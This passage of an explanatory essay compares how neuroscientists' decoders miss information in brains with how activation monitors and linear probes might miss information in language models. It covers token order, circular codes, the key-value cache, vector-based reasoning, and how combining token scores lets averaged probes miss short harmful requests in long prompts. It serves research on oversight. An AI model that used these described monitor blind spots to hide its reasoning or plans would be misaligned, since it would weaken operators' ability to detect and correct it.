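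The researchers gave every neuron this property artificially by adding noise that made its average response the same for both tasks but kept the differences between individual conditions. Before this change, a linear decoder that read the whole population identified the task, the first object and the second object with peak accuracies close to 100%. Afterwards it could still identify the task, though its accuracy started at chance and rose as the monkeys had more to remember. Accuracy was also higher when the decoder read more neurons. The same held for each object when the researchers removed the neurons' average preferences for that object.

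The decoder used differences in how each neuron responded across conditions. The researchers had not recorded all 237 neurons at the same time and had combined responses from different sessions, so the decoder can't have relied on the kind of trial-by-trial matching that X and Y show.

Mixed neurons also explain why a linear decoder was enough here. Like neuron Z, they respond to combinations, which lets a weighted sum separate patterns that it otherwise couldn't. To measure this benefit, the researchers estimated how many ways of splitting the 24 conditions into two groups a linear decoder could learn. There are 2²⁴ possible splits, or about 17 million. With the recorded neurons and additional ones simulated from them, the estimate came close to that maximum. With simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable, it stayed below 2⁸, or 256.

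When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the number of learnable splits fell sharply, but a decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately. Someone who monitored only the memory of the objects would have seen nothing wrong. The change was in the nonlinear part of the neurons' mixed responses, though here too a lapse of attention could explain both the change and the mistakes.

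Mixing may have a further advantage. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared idealized codes in which each neuron responds to one particular combination of O features out of a total of K. They measured how far apart the responses to the two most similar stimuli lie (Δ) and how much energy the responses cost (P, the sum of the squared firing rates). The ratio is:

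Δ² / P = 2O / K

With two features, shape and colour, neurons that respond to one feature each have O = 1. A red square activates the "red" neuron and the "square" neuron, which uses 2 units of energy. Changing the square to a triangle turns one neuron off and another on, a squared distance of 2, so the ratio of squared distance to energy is 1. If one neuron responds only to red squares and another only to red triangles, then O = 2. The squared distance is still 2, but each stimulus uses only 1 unit of energy, so the ratio is 2. For the same energy, noise is therefore less likely to turn one response into the other. In many of the cases Johnston and colleagues examined, mixing reduced decoding errors by orders of magnitude.

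How much real neurons mix variables is less certain. Vaccari and colleagues collect reports of nonlinear mixing from sensory, prefrontal and motor areas, but *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited amounts in both areas. Some of the disagreement could come from the tasks. Vaccari and colleagues point out that a neuron may seem to respond to a single variable only because the experiment didn't vary the others it responds to. Inspecting a language model's units one at a time presents a similar difficulty, since superposition also spreads features over many units.

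### What brain scans average out

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, which electrodes can't, but it measures neural activity indirectly, through the changes in blood oxygen that follow it. It gives one number for each voxel, a small block of tissue containing many thousands of neurons. Researchers once mostly asked whether a region as a whole became more active. In multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), they instead train a decoder on the pattern across many voxels, which can reveal differences that are lost in the region's average.

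In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) checked this method against electrode recordings. Macaques have six patches of cortex, called face patches, in which most neurons fire more for faces than for other objects, according to *Intelligent Information Loss* (2015). The monkeys saw photographs of five men, each from five viewpoints. Four monkeys had electrodes in their face patches and five had fMRI scans, with one monkey in both groups.

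Pattern analysis of the scans recovered the viewpoint from every face patch. It could not recover the face's identity from any of them, even though neurons in the patches nearest the front of the brain carried identity very strongly. The contrast was sharpest in a patch labelled AL, where the neurons carry both viewpoint and identity but the analysis recovered only viewpoint.

Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure to how the neurons are arranged. Neurons that prefer the same viewpoint tend to sit together, while those that prefer the same person are more scattered. Suppose a voxel has 1,000 neurons, and each fires 20 spikes per second for whichever of two faces it prefers and 10 for the other. If 700 of them prefer the first face, the voxel produces 17,000 spikes per second for that face and 13,000 for the other. If the preferences split evenly, it produces 15,000 for both, although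 every neuron distinguishes the faces. A random mixture would rarely split exactly evenly, but the typical difference would be about 2% of the total for 1,000 neurons and about 0.2% for 100,000, which noise in the scan could easily hide.

*Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?* (Neuroskeptic, 2015) compares the scanner to a person with poor eyesight who can see a pile of sand but not the same grains spread over a surface. Issa (2013) mapped the object preferences of neurons in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognizing objects. After smoothing, these maps matched the fMRI maps quite well, but the recordings also held finer detail that the scans missed, which fits Neuroskeptic's explanation.

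Scans can sometimes reveal a face's identity. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports that they did so in people who saw two famous faces and two cups. This doesn't contradict the monkey experiment, because the species, the familiarity of the faces and the scanning method all differed. Whether a scan reveals a variable seems to depend on the variable and on the details of the measurement. Neurons may still carry information that pattern analysis doesn't find.

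### Bringing back a memory with a flash

Working memory holds information for a few seconds, such as a phone number you are about to dial. The traditional explanation is that some neurons keep firing until the memory is no longer needed. But when Watanabe and Funahashi gave monkeys a second task, the firing that distinguished one memory from another almost disappeared, while the monkeys' performance suffered relatively little.

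Such results led some researchers to propose that synapses, the connections between neurons, can store a memory. When a neuron fires, some of its synapses briefly change strength. The pattern of changed strengths could preserve the memory while the neurons are quiet, and the synapses would then alter the next signal differently depending on what they stored. Researchers call this kind of memory "activity-silent".

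In *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography* (2015), Wolff, Ding and colleagues looked for such a memory in people. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of neurons, but the recording follows changes within milliseconds. The 24 participants completed 1,600 trials each. In each trial, they saw a striped disc at a random angle for a fifth of a second, and later judged whether another disc was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from it. On half of the trials, a bright black-and-white bull's-eye appeared about 1.2 seconds after the first disc. The bull's-eye was always the same and had nothing to do with the task.

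The decoder used 17 electrodes at the back of the head. For each trial, it checked whether the voltages were closer to the average for discs at similar angles or to the average for discs turned by 90 degrees. It could tell the angles apart while the disc was visible and shortly afterwards, but during the wait its performance dropped almost to chance. The participants had not forgotten the angle, since a model of their answers estimated that they were purely guessing on only about 7% of trials.

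After the bull's-eye appeared, the decoder could clearly tell the remembered angles apart again. Since the bull's-eye was identical on every trial, any difference in the response must have come from the brain's state. Wolff and colleagues compare this to sonar, in which the echo of a known sound reveals the shape of something unseen. Researchers can disturb a language model's activations for a similar purpose.

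The flash showed that information about the angle was still in the brain, but not how it was stored. The information could have been in changed synapses or in ongoing activity too weak for this decoder to detect. To support the synaptic explanation, the researchers relied on the decoder's near-failure before the flash.

### Was the memory silent?

In 2017, Wolff and other colleagues repeated the test with memories that people were not attending to. Participants remembered more than one disc, and a cue told them which to concentrate on. When they would still need the other disc later, the decoder detected its angle only after the flash. When they could forget the other disc, the decoder did not detect its angle even after the flash. Many researchers took this as leading evidence for silent storage.

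In *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) decoded the same recordings using the power of the alpha rhythm instead of the voltage at each moment. Alpha power measures how strongly the voltage swings at about ten cycles per second. It carried the angle of the unattended disc throughout the wait if participants would need that angle later, but not if they could forget it.

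Voltage and power can differ in this way because a rhythm may be at a different point in its cycle on each trial. Its upward and downward swings then cancel in the average voltage, but its power doesn't cancel. Similarly, the total x + y had the same average for A and B but varied by different amounts. Barbosa and colleagues prefer another explanation, that slow drifts in the voltage hid a weak signal that alpha power preserved better.

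They also searched the voltage again with more statistical power, by smoothing the recordings, averaging the decoder's accuracy over the last fifth of a second before the flash and pooling all the participants. The evidence for the unattended angle then fell just short of the usual standard (p = 0.06, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong 6% of the time). For discs that participants could forget, p was 0.48.

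Recording quality also mattered. Barbosa and colleagues separated sessions in which the decoder had worked well early in the wait from the rest. In the good sessions, they could decode the unattended angle throughout the wait (p = 0.002) and just before the flash (p = 0.039). Only those sessions showed the apparent return of the memory after the flash. Hair, skull thickness or a badly placed electrode could account for a poor session, and averaging poor sessions with good ones could make an active memory look silent.

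If the memory was active all along, one possible reason the flash made it easier to decode is that the flash reduced noise. Suppose two remembered angles produce voltages that differ by 1 unit, while the voltage varies by 4 units from trial to trial. The ratio of signal to noise is 0.25. If the flash reduces that variation to 2 units, the ratio doubles to 0.5 without any change in the memory signal. Barbosa and colleagues found that the flash did reduce variation between trials. In the 2015 data, trials with better decoding also varied less, but they found no significant link in the 2017 data. Another possibility is that the flash briefly strengthened the active memory.

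Barbosa and colleagues also simulated a network that stored memories silently in its synapses. A stimulus revived the memory on only some trials, which increased the variation between trials. Variation did not increase in the people who saw the flash, but it did in a separate experiment that used a magnetic pulse to the head. The researchers accept that the pulse may have revived a silent memory, though small shifts in the position of the magnetic coil could also have increased the variation.

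The alpha result undermines the main evidence from 2017 for silent storage, because that evidence depended on finding no activity. A decoder of alpha power found the memory in the same recordings where a decoder of voltage had missed it. Whether a memory appears silent therefore depends on the decoder and the recording method as much as on the brain. The result doesn't rule out synaptic storage, since a brain could keep the same memory in both its activity and its synapses.

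### Later flash experiments

Kandemir, Wilhelm and colleagues (2024), in *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states*, used both kinds of decoding from the start. Thirty people saw two coloured discs in turn, then a cue showing which colour they would have to report. The flash was a white disc. Before it appeared, the researchers could not decode either colour from the voltage. They could decode both colours from alpha power for a while after the cue, but later only the one participants had to report.

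After the flash, the voltage carried information about both colours. The signal for the unneeded colour was much weaker and lasted less than a tenth of a second, but that colour had not been detected in alpha power just before the flash. A silent memory should produce this result, but so would a weak active memory if 30 participants were too few to reveal it in alpha power. The objection that Barbosa and colleagues raised to the earlier experiments therefore still applies.

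People's answers also shifted slightly away from the unneeded colour. Kandemir and colleagues take this as a sign that the colour had stayed in memory. But the two colours could have influenced each other before the cue made one of them irrelevant, so the shift is only modest evidence about what the brain held when the flash appeared.

*Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout* (Karabay, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the flash works only by reducing noise. Thirty people each completed 2,304 trials in which they remembered the angle of a disc with wide or narrow stripes. The flash had wide or narrow rings, so its spacing either matched that of the stripes or didn't. Spacing was irrelevant to the task. If the flash only steadies the whole recording, a match should make no difference. But if it passes through the neurons or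 synapses that hold the memory, a matching flash should reach them better.

Matching flashes made the remembered angle easier to decode, but they did not reduce the variation between trials or the alpha power any more than other flashes did. A general reduction in noise, one of the two explanations that Barbosa and colleagues offered, therefore can't fully explain the result. Their other explanation, that the flash briefly strengthens an active memory, remains possible because a matching flash could affect an active memory as easily as a silent one. Karabay and colleagues designed their prediction to hold in either case.

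Better recordings could eventually reveal all of a brain's activity during the wait, but they would still miss a memory stored only in synapses until another signal passed through those synapses. Barbosa and colleagues therefore recommend looking for positive signs of a stored trace, preferably after the memory has stopped being useful. They cite an experiment in which neurons that had helped hold a memory fired more synchronously after the trial ended, when the memory could not be decoded from their activity.

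## Where could a language model carry information in timing, phase or stored state?

In a standard language model, each unit computes one number per token, and the layers run in a fixed order. The model has no spikes, so nothing in it corresponds to a neuron firing five milliseconds early. The codes that neuroscientists missed have only loose counterparts in such a model.

| In the brain | Closest counterpart in a language model | Main difference |
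|---|---|---|
| Number of spikes | Size of one number, or of a weighted sum of numbers | The recording adds no noise |
| Timing of spikes | Which tokens carry a signal, and in what order | Tokens come in steps that anyone can count |
| Phase within a rhythm | Angle of a point on a circle drawn by two weighted sums | The angle needs no background rhythm |
| Joint activity of neurons | Combinations of numbers in one activation | The operator can record all the numbers at once |
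| Memory in synapses | Key-value cache | Each entry comes from an activation that the operator could also record |

Language models also avoid most of the difficulties that troubled neuroscientists. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out that researchers studying artificial networks can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and can return to the same neurons later and find them unchanged. If a monitor leaves a channel unread, it is because its designers did not choose to read it.

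Recording only part of a model's activity can be sensible, because recording everything is expensive and someone still has to find a way to decode it. An operator who kept only the text can also run the model on it again and record whatever the monitor ignored, whereas a laboratory that saved only spike counts can't recover the timing of the spikes.

Reproducing exactly the same numbers takes some care. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial services can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that a service processes several requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the software adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can slightly change the result. For example,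 in ordinary computer arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Software that always adds in the same order produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B, with an overhead of about 62%, which later work cut to about 34%. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical results without such software when the inputs, type of chip, software versions, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same. An operator who wants to reproduce a run exactly should therefore save those settings along with the text.

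### Token position as time

The closest thing to time in a language model is position in the text. For example, an AI agent that messages a stranger can leak the password in a file only if it read the file first. Suppose a probe gives each of these two events a score of 3 and every other token a score of 0. The average and maximum over tokens are the same whichever event comes first, so both rules lose the order of events, much as a spike count loses which half of the cycle the spikes fell in.

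The loss may matter less than it did for spikes, because attention carries information forward. By the time the agent writes its message, the current activation may reflect that the agent has read the file. A probe could then detect the sequence from that activation alone. How serious the problem is depends on how much of the past each activation contains.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely a weighted sum of earlier tokens' activations could match a token's activation in two language models. With 500 earlier tokens, the best-fitting sum accounted for up to 80% of the activation's variance. Some of that match would occur even with random data. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model used in the paper's later tests, has 2,304 numbers per activation, and 500 random directions in a space of that size would capture about 22% of a random activation. The method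 also fits the weights to the current activation, so the 80% is a better measure of how much that activation resembles earlier ones than of how well anyone could have predicted it.

The estimated number of independent values needed to describe the activations at a given position, across many texts, rose steadily along the text. It hardly changed in artificial data whose statistics were the same at every position. Later activations seem to hold more information, presumably because the model has more context to track.

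Sparse autoencoders make no allowance for either finding. Training minimises a total with one separate term per token:

total = (error₁ + λ·penalty₁) + (error₂ + λ·penalty₂) + …

Here λ sets how much the penalty on the coefficients counts. Lubana and colleagues read this as a statement about probability. Minimising the total amounts to finding the most probable coefficients z, given a prior belief about them in which larger penalties are less likely. Because the penalties add up, the corresponding probabilities multiply:

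P(z₁, z₂, …) ∝ exp(−λ·penalty₁) × exp(−λ·penalty₂) × …

Using a product of separate terms treats the tokens as independent, so shuffling all of a document's activations would not change the training total. The prior is also identical at every position, so it can't account for later tokens needing more directions than early ones. When an activation needs more directions than the autoencoder's budget allows, the autoencoder can describe two almost identical activations with different sets of directions.

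This does not mean that the autoencoder discards the context. An activation that reflects the past still reflects it when the autoencoder processes it alone. The trouble lies in how the autoencoder divides the activation up, and Lubana and colleagues built an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, to divide it differently:

activation = predictable part + novel part

The method computes the predictable part by first rewriting every activation as coefficients on a learned set of directions. It compares the current token with each earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes a weighted average of the earlier tokens' coefficients. It then subtracts the result from the current activation and passes the remainder, the novel part, to an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Training minimises the error of the two parts together. The sparsity requirement and the independence assumption apply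 only to the novel part.

It was trained on activations from a billion tokens. Across stories, web text and code, it explained 73 to 79% of the variance, about the same as the best ordinary autoencoders (72 to 79%). The predictable part made up roughly three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length but alone explained only 11 to 17% of the variance, compared with about 65% for the novel part. A component that is large but changes slowly would produce this combination.

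Several tests then compared what the parts contained.

- In 50 generated stories with clear breaks between events, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and much less similar across events. Ordinary autoencoders mostly grouped tokens by word, so that one "and" resembled another "and" from elsewhere in the story.
- The team split the activations into slowly and quickly changing components with equal energy. On a similarity scale whose maximum is 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one. The ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.36 and 0.54.
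- "The old man the boat" misleads readers because "man" is the verb. In 50 sentences of this type and 50 plain versions ("The sailors man the boat"), the predictable part related the subject, verb and object in much the same way. The autoencoders' descriptions changed a lot between the two types.
- The model read a list of 500 words, such as "apple" and "car", produced by a random walk between points on a small map. The predictable part reproduced the layout of the map, which the model could have learned only from the order of the words. Replacing it with the version for another point changed the model's next word as the map predicted for four of the nine points, and no other method managed this for any.
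- In 1,000 conversations, the predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly from early tokens to late ones.

None of this work involved deception or misuse, and the map is the only case where the researchers changed the predictable part and observed the model's behaviour. Lubana and colleagues also note that the method uses a single attention step, and that it worked well in the middle of the models but less well in a deeper layer. There is good evidence that activations contain slow signals that standard sparse autoencoders describe badly, but much weaker evidence about how a monitor would handle them. A linear probe trained on labelled examples has no independence prior, and if each activation repeats much of the past, reading one token at a time loses less information than the comparison with spikes suggests. The risk of missing something is greatest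 for an auditor who searches an autoencoder's directions for, say, a plan that the model maintains over several hundred tokens.

Other groups have since found the same gap. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a direction outlasts the tokens that trigger it. Adding coefficients from earlier tokens improves the reconstruction of later ones, but not when the earlier tokens come from shuffled documents. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that token-by-token training favours surface features, and that encouraging neighbouring tokens to have similar coefficients doesn't fully fix this, because the autoencoder still learns to reproduce individual tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training, which should bring out whatever characterises the turn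 but loses the order within it.

### Angles without a rhythm

A phase code puts information in an angle. Language models do something similar with concepts that repeat, such as days of the week. If the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and day d has the angle θ = 2πd/7, then two weighted sums of the activation are close to cos θ and sin θ. This places the seven days around a circle in calendar order. The first sum can't separate Tuesday from Sunday, because cos θ is the same for both, but the second sum can. A place cell's firing rate is ambiguous in the same way, and theta phase resolves the ambiguity.

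Circles suit arithmetic that wraps around. To find the day three days after Saturday, you can move three sevenths of the way around the circle from the point for Saturday. Small transformers trained on such sums use angles, which they can combine through identities like cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b. In larger models trained on ordinary text, Lee and colleagues list circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and spirals for numbers in three other models. They also list a recurrent network, an older type of model, that encoded a token's position in the size of the activation instead of its direction.

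If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle, with digit n at 36n degrees, a linear probe on the two coordinates can't reliably separate odd digits from even ones. The probe divides the circle with a straight line, so the digits on each side form an unbroken run. Odd and even digits alternate, so a run contains at most one more odd digit than even digits. The probe can therefore classify at most 6 of the 10 digits correctly, for example by calling only the digit 1 odd, while calling every digit even would get 5. Yet the angle fully determines whether a digit is odd or even, since cos 5θ is 1 for every even digit and −1 for every odd one. A linear probe could perfectly separate the digits below 5 from the rest, so whether it works on this circle depends on which digits it has to separate.

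The example holds only if those two coordinates are all there is to read, and real models usually have more. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, represents numbers on several circles at once, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The one that repeats every 2 is a single number, positive for even sums and negative for odd ones, so a linear probe can tell odd from even in that model.

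The probes that found these circles were linear, each estimating a sine or a cosine from a weighted sum. A circular feature is in this sense two linear features. The difficulty is choosing the right labels, because someone has to guess that the model uses a cycle and how long it is. A good guess greatly reduces the data needed. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes a probe with built-in sines and cosines that identified weekdays accurately after learning from only six, with one held back for testing.

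Feucht and colleagues also show that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model holds months on a circle of twelve, so one might reasonably but wrongly expect it to turn that circle instead. They established this by copying part of an activation from one prompt to another. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it answered 14 (or, oddly, 114) in more than 60% of cases, and never named a month.

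The model does the addition at layer 18 of the final token, where it holds the answer as a number. The answer does not lie on a circle of months until later, and the researchers could reliably detect that circle only from layers 22 to 25. Anyone who looked for it at layer 18 would have wrongly concluded that the model had no answer yet. On questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (where the sum is 30), the copying test still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. The number of months to add reaches the final token around layer 15, and after layer 18 the researchers could no longer cleanly change the answer by swapping that number.

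Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the angle has seven separate states, one for each day of the week, rather than varying continuously as theta phase does in a walking rat. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days, then replaced the activation at layer 2 with successive points along it. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. The same test at layer 28, close to the output, gave smoother changes, which may explain why other researchers had reported a continuous ring. An earlier result by Engels and colleagues had suggested a continuous angle, because phrases like "early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly towards Monday.

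The hour of the day did not fill the gaps between weekdays on the ring. In sentences such as "It was 9 am on Tuesday", the hour moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as "very rainy" moved it, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Almost all of the variation due to the hour (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring. Pushing the activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but pushing it along a separate "late minus early" direction shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Ordinary web text did not fill the gaps either, in a sample of nearly 50,000 passages that ended in a weekday.

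These findings make weekdays a poor example of a hidden phase code. Each weekday is easy to read because a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, and the hour also had an ordinary direction of its own. I take the circles as evidence that models use formats that the simplest reading of "one feature, one direction" leaves out. There is little evidence so far that anything a monitor needs is stored only in an angle.

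Many models use a phase code by design. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes rotary position encoding, which splits each key and query into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair rotates by ω per token, a query at position p has rotated by pω and a key at position j by jω. Their dot product depends on the difference, (p − j)ω, so attention can respond to the distance between two tokens. As in the hippocampus, an angle carries information only relative to another angle. This phase code doesn't hide anything from the operator, who already knows the position of every token.

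### What waits in the cache

A model does not have to keep everything it may need in the current activation, because attention can retrieve information from the key-value cache later. A monitor that reads only the newest token's activations can miss information that the model stored much earlier in the text and has not yet retrieved. The cache is therefore the closest thing in a standard model to a memory that holds information without showing it in current activations.

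The resemblance has a limit. Unlike changes in synapses, which a recording of neural activity can miss, cached keys and values are fixed functions of activations. Leaving out a rescaling, for a token at position p:

key = (h·W_K), turned by the angles for position p

value = h·W_V

The weights W_K and W_V don't change while the model runs, so the cached keys and values can be recomputed from activations. Qasim and colleagues tested this in six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They deleted the cache, recomputed every key and value from stored activations, and got exactly the same 30 tokens of output. For one of the models, Gemma 3 4B, the cache takes 136 kilobytes per token and a single activation takes 5, but the extra data is redundant. A monitor that read every token's activation at every layer would therefore have access to everything in the cache. One that reads a single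 layer, as many do, might not have access to everything in the keys and values at other layers.

A monitor may have access to stored information without being able to decode it. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, found that the cache can hold information that the model rarely reads out. Their model read lines such as "Box F has the needle", followed by "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", and then had to complete "Box F contains:". The swap line names no object, but the model computed that line's keys and values after reading the earlier lines, so they could depend on what was in the boxes.

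Wu and Shomali left the cache unchanged and blocked the final question from attending to any line except the swap. Three models then gave the right object at most 6% of the time. Next, they trained a small add-on that changed only how the model read the cache at the question and the answer, and the models got 75 to 100% right. The training could not have put anything into the cache, because the original model wrote the cache each time. The same training with all the lines visible had little effect, with at most about a quarter right, so the gain came from learning to read the swap line.

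Without the add-on, the model uses the line as a pointer to the variable it needs. In a version with variables, a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11, so the line "a = b + 1" should give 19. When Wu and Shomali replaced the cache entries for that line with entries from "a = c + 1", the unmodified model answered 21 in 64% of cases, compared with 1% before the replacement. It had read the value of c from the line for c. The trained reader could also get a value directly from the cache with all the other lines hidden. That value came mainly from one token, the name of the variable that the operation reads, in layers 12 to 15 of 32.

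An add-on of this kind is a powerful decoder, and Wu and Shomali say that their test can't show whether it looks up a value or computes something new. Computation from scratch is less likely because, in one control, the add-on got only 5.5% of answers right from a later line of filler, even though the model had processed more of the text by then. A monitor that read only the final token would have missed the stored value, but the model was also failing to retrieve it, so the value had little chance to affect behaviour. A more worrying case would be information that the model stores early and does retrieve, at a point that no monitor reads.

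The obvious remedy is to score every token and combine the scores. Reading only the last token takes less compute. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that attention has updated the last token with information from all the earlier ones, so it can serve as a summary. In that paper's tests on business texts, the last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance content. However, a summary includes only information that was useful for the model to carry forward, and the model mostly did not carry forward Wu and Shomali's stored values.

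The effect of the combining rule is clearest in very long texts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The test prompts were mostly computer code, and some had a request for help with a cyberattack inserted.

| Rule for combining tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
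| Average with learned weights | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Highest single token | 0.4% | 7.76% |

Averaging token scores over a long prompt can hide a short harmful request. As an invented example, suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and the 100 tokens in a harmful request score 5 each while all the others score −1. The average is −0.9993, compared with −1 without the request. Learned weights give limited help because they have to sum to one. Even if each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request receives under 2% of the total weight. Averaging over a ten-token window inside the request gives a score of 5, wherever the request appears in the prompt. Taking the maximum score makes false positives more likely in longer texts, which have more chances for a harmless token to score high.

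Learned weights can work with suitable training. Kramár and colleagues reduced the share of missed attacks to 1.34% by training on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that learned weights did consistently worse than a plain average when positive examples were rare, probably because the probe then had few examples from which to learn what to weight. Giving both classes equal weight helped substantially.

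A short window can also miss patterns spread over more tokens than it covers. In conversations that became harmful over several turns, the windowed probe missed 26% of attacks. A text monitor that read the whole conversation missed 14%, but it raised false alarms on more of the harmless conversations about security (20%, compared with 11% for the probe). Detecting a pattern that doesn't appear in any ten-token window may require a decoder with memory, like the one Alfano and colleagues built.

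### Vectors in place of text

To continue a computation beyond one pass through its layers, a standard model has to write tokens, which anyone can read, and take them back as input. Some newer designs pass vectors along instead. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two, COCONUT and CODI, which take the final activation after the prompt, feed it back in as the next input, and repeat this a set number of times before writing an answer. COCONUT's training gradually replaces written reasoning steps with vectors, and CODI's compresses written reasoning into them.

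Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma works on a whole block of text at once, starting from random tokens and improving them over up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) measures the model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that never passes through something a person can interpret. This depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the corresponding standard model, if the vectors can't be interpreted, but only 1.1 times if they can.

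The vectors that DiffusionGemma passes on seem to be readable. Each is a weighted average of token vectors, with the model's current guesses as weights. Engels and colleagues kept only the eight most probable tokens per position, or only those with a probability above 3%, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most of the tokens above 3% were the same as, or similar to, the word that finally appeared at or near that position. Engels and colleagues warn that this readability depends on how DiffusionGemma works. A model without the averaging step, or one trained heavily on results alone, might pass on vectors that nobody can translate.

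An activation monitor can record vectors of this sort as it does other activations. A shift from written reasoning to vectors would do more harm to text monitors, and to people who use written reasoning to decide which labels to give a probe. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AISI based partly on interviews with 25 experts, notes that current AI systems store their memories and communicate with other systems in text. Future systems might store memories as vectors, or keep updating their weights between sessions. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason in vectors will become dominant.

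If a model's weights kept changing, they would be much more like synapses. A fact stored in the weights may not appear in any activation until a prompt calls it up, so a complete recording of the activations in a harmless session could contain no trace of it. The operator could compare the weights before and after the change, which neuroscientists cannot do with a living person's synapses, but a monitor that reads only activations could not detect the fact until the right prompt came along.

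## Can a linear probe miss a feature that is in the activation?

A linear probe can miss a feature even when the activation fully determines it, and a single number is enough to show how. Suppose a model stores two yes/no features, z₁ and z₂, in one number. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and

h = z₁ + 2z₂

| z₁ | z₂ | h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

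A threshold of 1.5 reads z₂ without error. No threshold can do the same for z₁, because it would have to put 1 and 3 on one side and 0 and 2 on the other. A threshold can get at most three of the four cases right. For example, a threshold of 0.5 wrongly detects z₁ only when h is 2. Choosing a different weight doesn't help, because multiplying h by a number only stretches or flips the scale. A lookup table with four entries can read both features without error.

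If we add a third feature as 4z₃, h ranges from 0 to 7, and z₁ is present when h is odd. The best threshold on h is right in all 8 cases for z₃, 6 for z₂, and only 5 for z₁, one more than guessing would get. A lookup table with eight entries is still correct in every case.

In this example, h is a sum of fixed directions, one per feature, which is the format that linear probes assume. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers have often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation is such a sum, and linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover a feature's value from the activation. All three features here have a linear representation, but only z₃ is fully accessible to a linear probe. Someone who wants to change a feature can use its linear representation, by adding the feature's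 direction to the activation, but a monitor needs linear accessibility to read the feature's value.

### Superposition and interference

Real activations have thousands of numbers, and models probably don't pack features together like binary digits. They do seem to store more features than an activation has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space with d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with d.

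The price of superposition is interference. If the activation is h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …, a probe for z₁ with weights b₁ gives the score

b₁·h = z₁(b₁·a₁) + z₂(b₁·a₂) + z₃(b₁·a₃) + …

The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference from whichever other features are active.

When there are no more features than dimensions, probes can usually avoid interference completely. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and a probe with weights (0, 1) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". The probes avoid interference even though the features' directions are only 45 degrees apart, because each probe is at right angles to the other feature's direction. Once features outnumber dimensions, no set of probes can avoid all interference. Superposition can still work if few features are active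 at a time, since inactive features don't interfere.

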